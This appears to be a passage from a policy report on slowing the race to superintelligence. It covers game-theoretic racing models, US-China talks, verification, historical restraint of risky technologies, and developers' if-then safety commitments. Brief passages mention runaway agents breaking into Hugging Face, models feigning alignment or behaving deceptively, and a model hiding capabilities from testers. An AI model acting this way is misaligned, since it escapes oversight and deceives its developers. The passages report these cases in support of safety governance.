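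*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* replies that people who know about the curse can allow for it by demanding stronger evidence before they act. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not support their advice to defer to the group. Neither reply is very reassuring about superintelligence. A laboratory that wants to beat its rivals has little reason to correct for its own optimism, and history is a weak guide here because it contains no case in which one person's mistake killed everyone.

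### Racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that compete to build the first superintelligence. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its safety level. In this model, the danger can grow when teams know more about one another's capabilities.

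Suppose two teams each have a capability somewhere between 0 and 1, and each cares only about winning safely. If they know neither their own capability nor their rival's, the best choice for both is a safety level of 0.5, because lowering it further would win more races but make each win more dangerous. The risk of disaster is then 50%. If they know both capabilities, the weaker team will cut its safety to try to overtake. The stronger team must cut its own until it would win even against a rival with no safety, so its safety equals its lead. Two random capabilities differ by a third on average, which makes the average risk 67%. The risk rises as the lead shrinks, and is 90% when the lead is 0.1.

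Companies may race even when they would prefer that nobody built the technology. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once there are enough firms, each keeps racing even after the expected value of success turns negative. Suppose a race has a 60% chance of ending in a catastrophe that costs each firm 100, and that winning safely is worth 100. A firm that stays out expects to lose 60, because the catastrophe would hit it anyway. If it joins and has a one in three chance of winning when the race ends safely, it expects to lose only about 47. Even if its entry raised the risk to 65%, it would expect to lose about 53, so it would still join.

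Dziuda gives this explanation in UChicago Harris (2026). Her co-author Bueno de Mesquita adds there that it may explain why some executives ask for regulation while investing billions. They might sincerely want a rule that slows everyone but still not slow down on their own.

Economic models give conflicting answers about whether fewer competitors would make the race safer. In the 2026 model, more firms lead each to spend a larger share of its resources on speed. When there are few firms, giving them more resources can make them safer, because they then have enough for both speed and safety. An earlier model by one of the same economists, Polborn (2025), gives the opposite result on the number of competitors: the danger comes from having at least two, and additional ones make everyone less reckless. A government should therefore not merge AI companies based on either model alone.

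### One laboratory's restraint

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much less one company can achieve than a rule that binds all of them. Three laboratories race from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the milestones that the AI Futures Project uses. A laboratory that goes faster collects its profits sooner and is more likely to lead the market, but it bears only a third of the extra danger. It will accept another month of delay only if that month lowers the total hazard by at least

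Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the market favours an early arrival, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With Gan's figures, this is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. If one rule set the pace for all three, nobody could overtake anybody, and they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

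| Arrangement | Share of computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% each | 75% |
| One laboratory slows down alone | 0.06% for that one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| A common rule that allows at most a year's delay | 7.7% each | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% each | 6% |

The race takes 18 months, or 69 under the strictest rule. That rule comes close to banning capability research, although the laboratories could still use most of their chips to serve customers.

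These numbers are Gan's illustrations, not forecasts. The 75% risk from racing comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If that risk is 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. More importantly, the large benefit of delay is partly an assumption, because Gan sets the speed of safety research so that a one-year pause before the race cuts the risk from 75% to 40%. If researchers learned nothing during the extra months, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the laboratories down. The comparison between one laboratory and three is more useful because it shows how much of a company's sacrifice its rivals can undo.

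Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice they would withhold some findings, and rivals abroad could use the ones they published.

### If the rival won't stop

Many people oppose restraint because they expect a less careful country to take the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the hope for an international safety treaty "seems fanciful". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes this passage and disputes it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Whether the AI race fits that description depends on how dangerous it is.

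Suppose two countries each value a safe victory at 100, a truce at 60, a safe race that either might win at 25, a safe defeat at −50, and a catastrophe at −1,000. The table gives one country's expected payoff at two levels of risk.

| What the two countries do | 2% risk if one races, 4% if both do | 5% risk if one races, 10% if both do |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country races | 78 | 45 |
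| Only the rival races | −69 | −97.5 |
| Both race | −16 | −77.5 |

At the lower risk, the country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma and a truce would need enforcement. At the higher risk, the country wants to race only if its rival does. Each would then keep a truce as long as it believed the other would, much like the students who knew the threshold. Two governments that disagree about the risk may therefore disagree about which game they are playing.

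In *The Suicide Region*, Tan observes that great uncertainty normally gives an investor a reason to wait, yet the United States and China are speeding up despite acknowledging the danger. Tan explains this as a race to pre-empt the other side, since waiting keeps a choice open only if nobody else can take it away.

A country with a large lead can slow down somewhat without much risk of being overtaken. Suppose it has an 80% chance of building superintelligence first, with a 5% risk of catastrophe, while its rival's system would carry a 15% risk. The overall risk is 7%. If the leader slows down enough to halve its own risk, but its chance of arriving first falls to 40%, the overall risk rises to 10%. If it slows down as much but keeps its 80% chance, the overall risk falls to 5%. The objection to restraint therefore weakens as the lead grows. *Against racing to AGI* argues that cooperation,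 perhaps combined with deterrence, would bring most of the benefits people expect from winning, at much less risk. That would work only if the rival responded to cooperation or deterrence.

### Proposals to set the pace

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed on the need for pacing and promised to accept evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had itself delayed a model over safety concerns,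 according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

Later that month, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary and does not cover the speed of development. In Gan's model, even if audits led every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, partly because the laboratories would race faster in response.

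Companies have so far accepted inspection more readily than a limit on speed. The racing models would predict this, since an evaluator puts a company at little disadvantage if its rivals have one too, while a slower pace could lose it the market. Evaluators could still be valuable if they found evidence that persuaded governments to impose a common limit.

Such a limit would also protect the companies already at the frontier, an advantage that the London policy institute Chatham House has warned about. If every company had to do research at the same slow rate, a newcomer could never catch up. Competitors who meet to agree on a pace might also discuss prices. Gan suggests that the law should treat agreements on research and safety separately from those on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless. Letting a public body set the limit would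 reduce this danger, though companies would still lobby over its terms.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. They used different names for the subject. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government on an "AI Dialogue". Both governments promised another exchange in or by November.

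Before that month's summit in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would use the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, compare ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Presidents Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's state news agency, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. News reports of the summit do not mention a formal session of the dialogue or any limit on how capable a system either country may build.

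The spoken agreement could reduce the risk that an AI system starts a war by mistake, but it would not stop either country from building a superintelligence that its own people could not control. The incident channel may be more useful. If runaway agents broke into a Chinese ministry as they broke into Hugging Face, a prompt warning from Washington could stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an act of war.

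Neither side has stopped competing. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". A leader who believes that will struggle to accept any limit that might let the other side win.

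### Checking that the other side complies

If the two countries did agree on a limit, each would want proof that the other was keeping to it. Inspectors could look for large data centres, which need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, that developers keep records explaining each copy, and that governments track chip sales so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

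Inspectors can find chips more easily than they can tell what the chips are used for. In Gan's model, laboratories use the same chips to serve customers and to do research, so a laboratory could cheat by disguising research as customer service. Under the strictest common rule, each laboratory spends 0.06% of its computing power on capability research and finishes in 69 months. By Gan's formula, a laboratory that secretly spent 1% would finish in about 46 months, which would raise its chance of winning the market from one in three to about 74%. To catch it, inspectors would have to detect the misuse of about 1% of its computing power. A looser limit would be easier to check, because cheating by a similar amount would save much less time.

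A laboratory could also stay within its limit and move far ahead if it found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power. Inspectors might detect this by testing its models, but a country is unlikely to let a rival's inspectors test its best systems or read its research. Soviet objections to intrusive inspection helped defeat the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946.

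The models also have somewhat conflicting implications for how much inspectors should reveal. Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous, whereas Gan cites work by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The difference is that only Fudenberg and Koh's firms are trying to sustain an agreement. An inspectorate trusted by both sides could confirm that each was within the limit without revealing how close either had come to it. But if it found that one side had broken the limit, it would have to tell the other side that it might be falling behind.

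## Technologies restrained before harm was shown

Scientists and governments have sometimes tried to restrain a technology while its danger was still theoretical or only partly proven, as with recombinant DNA, atomic energy, ozone-depleting chemicals and, most recently, mirror life. The results depended on who could stop the work, what they gave up by stopping, whether others could detect violations, and whether the rules could change as people learned more.

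### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned an experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. He intended to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist objected that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

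In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments the group found most worrying, such as giving bacteria new toxins or genes from animal viruses. The group admitted relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". Scientists seem to have complied. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when some 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume.

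They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this idea into detailed guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to sealed cabinets behind airlocks. For some experiments, scientists also had to use bacteria weakened so that fewer than one cell in 100 million could keep the foreign DNA alive outside the laboratory. The NIH prohibited a few experiments.

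Researchers then assessed the risks. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Two years later, experimenters found that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The NIH gradually relaxed its restrictions from 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions or were exempt from the rules.

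James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the episode as needless alarm. In *Asilomar 1975: DNA modification secured* (2008), Berg credits the conference with winning the public trust that let research go ahead. Watson was right that the early estimates of danger were too high, at least for ordinary experiments. Scientists have since done vast numbers of them without an epidemic, but nobody had that evidence in 1974. The rules slowed some research. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on human insulin to a British military laboratory to find strict enough containment. Even so, regulators approved insulin made by altered bacteria in 1982.

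Breaches were hard to detect. Researchers in San Francisco used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and the public learned of it only months later, from a journalist. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar while it was setting up a secret programme to make weapons using genetic engineering.

### Atomic energy

Atomic bombs had already killed well over 100,000 people when governments first discussed controlling them. The effect of one bomb was known, but nobody knew what would happen once rival states had many. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage all the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to enrichment plants.

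The reasoning came from an earlier report, largely the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so an inspector who finds one under national control has to guess what its owners intend. If only the international authority may run such plants, any national plant is a violation, whatever its purpose.

Baruch wanted no country to be able to veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto and wanted the bombs destroyed before controls were agreed, so each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Stalin might also have refused any terms that stopped his scientists from building a bomb. With help from spies, they were already well on the way to one, and they tested it in 1949.

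Governments later settled for a narrower agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to detect the loss of about one bomb's worth, which the agency defines as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

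Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) don't control the arsenals of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Inspectors can also miss what a state doesn't declare. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while they were checking its declared sites, and after the programme was discovered in 1991, the IAEA sought wider powers to visit undeclared ones. Inspectors who find a violation can only report it.

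In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspections probably helped limit their spread, as did the American and Soviet security guarantees that persuaded many allies they didn't need their own.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, then gives it up to a free oxygen atom and can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way.

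British scientists reported in 1985 that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%, far more than anyone had predicted. They suspected CFCs, but others blamed changes in the winds. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before the cause was settled. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the talks relied on models of future ozone loss, and that negotiators deliberately did not consider the Antarctic hole. Aircraft flying through the hole at the time found that ozone was lowest where chlorine compounds were highest, but the results came out two weeks after the signing.

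When countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, they had a well-tested chemical theory but no proof that CFCs had already damaged the ozone layer. They agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s and to have experts review the evidence at least every four years. They could then tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries brought the date forward to 1996.

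Substitutes made it much easier to restrict CFCs, although they were not ready when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980 because customers would not pay more for them without regulation. It resumed once controls looked likely, and the treaty then guaranteed a market. Restrictions were also easier for DuPont to accept because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

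Anyone with the right instruments can look for breaches of the CFC ban, because CFCs mix into the air worldwide. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had risen since 2012, although its production had supposedly ended. Other researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. None exists, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution could not produce one because every molecule would have to change at once, and evolution works in small steps.

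A laboratory might be able to make a mirror bacterium, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al.) warned against trying. Immune systems, most antibiotics, and the viruses and predators that kill bacteria all work by recognising molecular shapes, and might not recognise reversed ones. A mirror bacterium could live on nutrients whose molecules have no left- or right-handed form. It might then cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants while spreading through soil and water with little to stop it.

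Much of the case that mirror bacteria are dangerous is extrapolation. Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026) reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work against them, but the evidence that they could evade immune systems is less certain. Laboratories could test immune evasion without making a whole organism. But The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that nobody can confirm whether a mirror bacterium would spread unchecked without creating one.

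Some of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had worked on creating mirror cells. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass recall that they began developing one around 2018. The US National Science Foundation granted $4 million to a mirror-cell project in 2019. Drew Endy, a bioengineer quoted by Stanford University (2024), put the cost of a serious attempt at about $500 million, and no one had organised such an effort.

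The scientists lost little besides the goal itself when they gave up on creating mirror bacteria. The main practical use for the bacteria would be to manufacture mirror molecules, which last longer in the body than ordinary ones and could make good drugs. The WHO thinks chemists could make enough of these molecules without bacteria.

By late 2026, restraint on mirror life was still mostly voluntary. According to Think Global Health, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement in February 2025 against creating it unless research shows convincingly that it would be safe. The outlet's contributors knew of no scientist still pursuing it. ECOticias names the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy among the funders that have refused to support it. Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. A UNESCO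 committee called for a global moratorium, and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers recommended a forum to work out rules.

The United States went furthest. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) classed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which federal agencies may not fund. Estimates of the risk from altered bird flu, in the same field, had differed by a factor of millions. A federally funded scientist whose work turns out to meet the definition must stop and report it within 24 hours, and one who fails to report can lose funding for up to five years. But the policy does not generally prohibit purely computational research, stopping privately funded work would require a new law, and there is no binding international ban.

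Scientists also disagree about which research to restrict. A mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that builds a cell's proteins, would make useful molecules easier to produce and would also be a large step towards a mirror organism. WHO notes that some scientists would forbid making one. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports a poll of professionals in which 27% wanted to prohibit research aimed at creating mirror organisms, 31% opposed a prohibition and 42% were unsure. Even so, 80% thought governments should already be considering the matter. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist who makes mirror molecules, says in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms are far beyond present science.

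The gradual learning that helped with recombinant DNA and ozone may not be possible with mirror life. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) that there are few reliable early warnings, and that the first successful experiment might make containment impossible. They want the United States to work openly with China and to promise not to make mirror life even if it suspects that someone else is trying.

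### Where superintelligence fits

| Technology | Who could act | What restraint cost | Could others see a breach? | How the rules changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists and their funders | A seven-month pause, then slower research | Often not | The NIH relaxed them as tests came back reassuring |
| Atomic energy | At first, the United States and the Soviet Union | A decisive weapon | Large plants usually, secret programmes not always | The Baruch Plan failed, and inspectors later gained wider powers |
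| CFCs | A few chemical companies and their governments | Moderate, because substitutes followed | Yes, in air samples | Governments tightened them on a schedule |
| Mirror life | A small group of scientists and funders | Very little | A large project perhaps, a small private one perhaps not | Voluntary pledges, then an American funding ban |
| Superintelligence | A few companies and governments | Very large profits and a possible military lead | Large data centres yes, copied software and new methods often not | Mostly voluntary so far |

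The most hopeful feature of the last row is that the leading AI developers, like the CFC producers, are few enough for governments to identify and regulate. But scientists such as Adamala could abandon their own projects, whereas AI researchers work for companies that can replace them. IFP, an American policy institute, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Corporations already dominate AI research, and Berg warned in 2008 that scientists who want to address a new danger should act before that happens.

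What governments would give up by restraining superintelligence is closest to what they would have given up by restraining atomic energy. A government that expects superintelligence to decide the next war will want at least as much reassurance as Stalin or Truman did. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in September 2026 that superpower rivalry and the money at stake made it too late to call for a halt, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. He suggested an international body that would do for AI some of what the IAEA does for nuclear energy.

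Superintelligence has no substitute comparable to those that replaced CFCs. Specialised AI systems could supply part of the benefit, since they might design drugs or materials without being able to run a company or plan a campaign. But they would not satisfy a government that wants a lead in every field, because the technology's value comes from its generality.

A nuclear inspector can detect the theft of 8 kg of plutonium by weighing the remaining stock. This kind of check doesn't work for AI models, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. The thief then needs only enough chips to run the copy, which is usually far fewer than the developer needed to train the model.

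Chips are therefore the best equivalent of uranium. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development if they decide to. Barnett and Scher warn that frontier projects may not always be as visible as they are now. Oppenheimer's idea could help in the meantime. If a treaty allowed large clusters of chips only at registered sites, an unregistered cluster would be a violation by itself, and inspectors would not have to determine its purpose. They would still have to check what the registered sites were doing.

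Rules that change with the evidence suit AI better than they suit mirror life, because weaker AI systems already give some warning, as in the attack on Hugging Face. But officials may wait for something worse before acting. Several policymakers whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed thought governance improves only after sizable disasters.

### How far to trust the comparison

People usually know how a historical case ended before they choose it, and they often choose it to support a view they already hold. Supporters of restraint can cite the ozone layer, while opponents can cite the early panic over recombinant DNA. The histories of tobacco and fossil fuels, in which demands for proof delayed action for decades, would give a different impression from either. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) lists the careful use of analogies among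 its five principles for governments.

A systematic search is some protection against this. In a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics said that regulators had acted against a nonexistent danger. They judged only four to be false alarms, including the 1976 US campaign to vaccinate the public against a swine flu pandemic that never came. In many of the others, the danger was real or still unsettled. This suggests that critics exaggerate how common false alarms are. It doesn't show how often precaution is a mistake, because the study covered only cases that critics had complained about, not everything that governments have restricted.

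Four cases are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Suppose an analyst counts recombinant DNA, ozone and, so far, mirror life as successes and the Baruch Plan as a failure. If she initially considered every success rate equally likely, she could say with 90% confidence only that the rate is between 34% and 92%. This estimate applies to superintelligence only if it is comparable to the four cases, which is disputed.

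A sample this small also can't show which conditions matter. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* lists five that made the pause on mirror life hold: scientists agreed that the harm could not be contained, no commercial money had been invested, the field was small, no state had staked its position on developing it first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work. AI lacks at least the second and fourth. The column suggests that scientists might still be pursuing mirror life if any of the five had been missing, but one case can't establish that. CFCs were an established business when governments restricted them, so restraint doesn't always require the absence of commercial money. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and very few of those have occurred.

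The hardest problem is that a prevented catastrophe looks the same as one that was never coming. Suppose there was a 10% chance that a danger was real, and the restraint was certain to prevent it. No catastrophe would occur whether or not the danger was real, so seeing none leaves the chance that it was real at 10%. If the restraint had only a 50% chance of working, seeing no catastrophe would lower that chance to about 5%. In neither case does the outcome prove supporters' claim that the restraint prevented a catastrophe, or critics' claim that the alarm was false.

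Other evidence can sometimes show whether a restraint was needed. Scientists relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA and no epidemic followed, so the danger from ordinary experiments must have been small. Scientists also measured ozone chemistry in the atmosphere and could calculate what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. Paul Newman and colleagues estimated in 2009 that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. If governments stop superintelligence and nothing goes wrong, they will have no such calculation to answer people who say it would have been safe, and they could not safely test that claim by lifting the ban.

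## Thresholds, risk ceilings and safety cases

Every method of controlling a dangerous technology depends on some knowledge of it. For example, a rule that requires a developer to stop at a danger sign fails if nobody can recognise the sign. When evidence is missing, a developer can release a system if the regulator has the burden of showing that it is dangerous, but not if the developer must show that it is safe.

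| Instrument | What someone must know | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment: take a stated protective step once a stated danger sign appears | Whether the sign has appeared | Usually whoever thinks it has |
| Risk ceiling: keep the estimated chance of catastrophe under a cap | The current risk, and how fast safety research lowers it | Outside assessors |
| Safety case: argue from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use | Whether the argument is sound | The developer |
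| Liability: pay for the harm | Who caused the harm and what it cost | The victims, afterwards |
| Prohibition until safety is shown | What to prohibit, and what would count as safe | Anyone who wants to lift it |

### If-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place". A developer that isn't ready must delay. People can make the same promise without agreeing on how likely the capability is, which makes the scheme attractive under deep uncertainty. Someone who expects the capability next year will expect the protections soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to do little more than run some tests. Karnofsky helped develop the scheme in 2023. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both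 Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

In his main example, the danger sign, or tripwire, is a model's ability to coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model crosses the tripwire if it gives that novice more than, say, a 10% chance of success. The developer may then release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get this help from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not even keep the model.

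The ideal test would ask novices to make and release the weapon with the model's help, and compare them with a group working without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, but testers can have volunteers work with a harmless germ that poses similar difficulties, or ask the model questions about biology. When Karnofsky wrote, most tests used questions. Answering them is easier than coaching a novice, so a model that fails is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not have crossed it.

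Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that developers act when tests show a model is near the tripwire. Choosing the buffer's width also requires knowledge of how much capabilities will grow while the developer builds the protections. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer, which the company dropped in October 2024 because the science of testing could not support a precise figure.

Karnofsky accepts that the scheme suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, so it offers little protection against gradual disempowerment. It also has no tripwire for a danger that nobody has thought of, although some protections, such as guarding models against theft, would help against many dangers. He expects voluntary promises to give way under commercial pressure and wants regulation to replace them eventually. Until then, he would let a company stop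 complying if a rival without such commitments is close to building a more capable model.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It withdrew that promise in February 2026.

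Anthropic (2026) explains that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models appear before such trials finish. The company adopted the stricter protections for its own models in May 2025 as a precaution, but the evidence was too weak to persuade other companies or governments to do the same.

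Anthropic also found that it could not meet the highest standards alone. It cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need government help. It argues too that the world could become less safe if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

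Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company still promises to delay in two situations. In one, it has or will soon have a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. In the other, it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic has not promised to delay if neither holds, perhaps because rivals keep their work secret. Karnofsky's escape clause releases a company when it learns that a careless rival is close, whereas Anthropic's new rule binds the company only when it learns that none is. In a secretive industry, a company will therefore usually have to stop at the tripwire under Karnofsky's rule, but usually won't under Anthropic's.

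Anthropic also replaced its fixed lists of protections for future models with a requirement for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. Its chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the argument is strong enough. The board and an independent trust must also approve the decision if it relies heavily on the claim that rivals create much of the risk anyway. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and outside experts must review it if it covers the most capable models and leaves out important information. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

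In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep gives the public little protection. The company's account of the evidence is still believable, because easy tests were always going to leave a gap in the evidence.

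*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that companies should pause now, as they would have promised to if they had set tripwires in 2020. Those tripwires might have included an AI behaving deceptively or pretending to share its developers' aims, and models have since done both or come close. But a tripwire can also turn out to be badly placed. In 2024 Anthropic decided that a model with an early level of ability to copy itself and operate alone did not require stricter protections after all, and made that threshold a trigger for further tests instead. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company moved a threshold because it learned something or because it no longer wanted to keep its commitment. Requiring an independent body's approval for such changes would help.

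### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI faced a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety policy. Later that month, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described OpenAI's work to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

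The company settled the question in 25 days, while Anthropic's biological tests remained ambiguous for much longer. One likely reason is that testers can let a model try to break into computers set up for the purpose and see whether it gets in. Nobody can safely test a biological weapon in the same way. A tripwire for loss of control would be harder still to test, because the model might hide the ability that the testers were looking for.

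OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. Under the policy Karnofsky described in 2024, OpenAI would develop a model further only if its risk stayed below Critical after safeguards. By 2026 the company's stated response to a Critical model was to require stronger safeguards during development and before release. The two rules could give the same result if the safeguards worked well enough, so the decision depends on how well they work. Reaching the threshold doesn't establish that, but it did lead OpenAI to try to find out before release.

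### A ceiling on monthly risk

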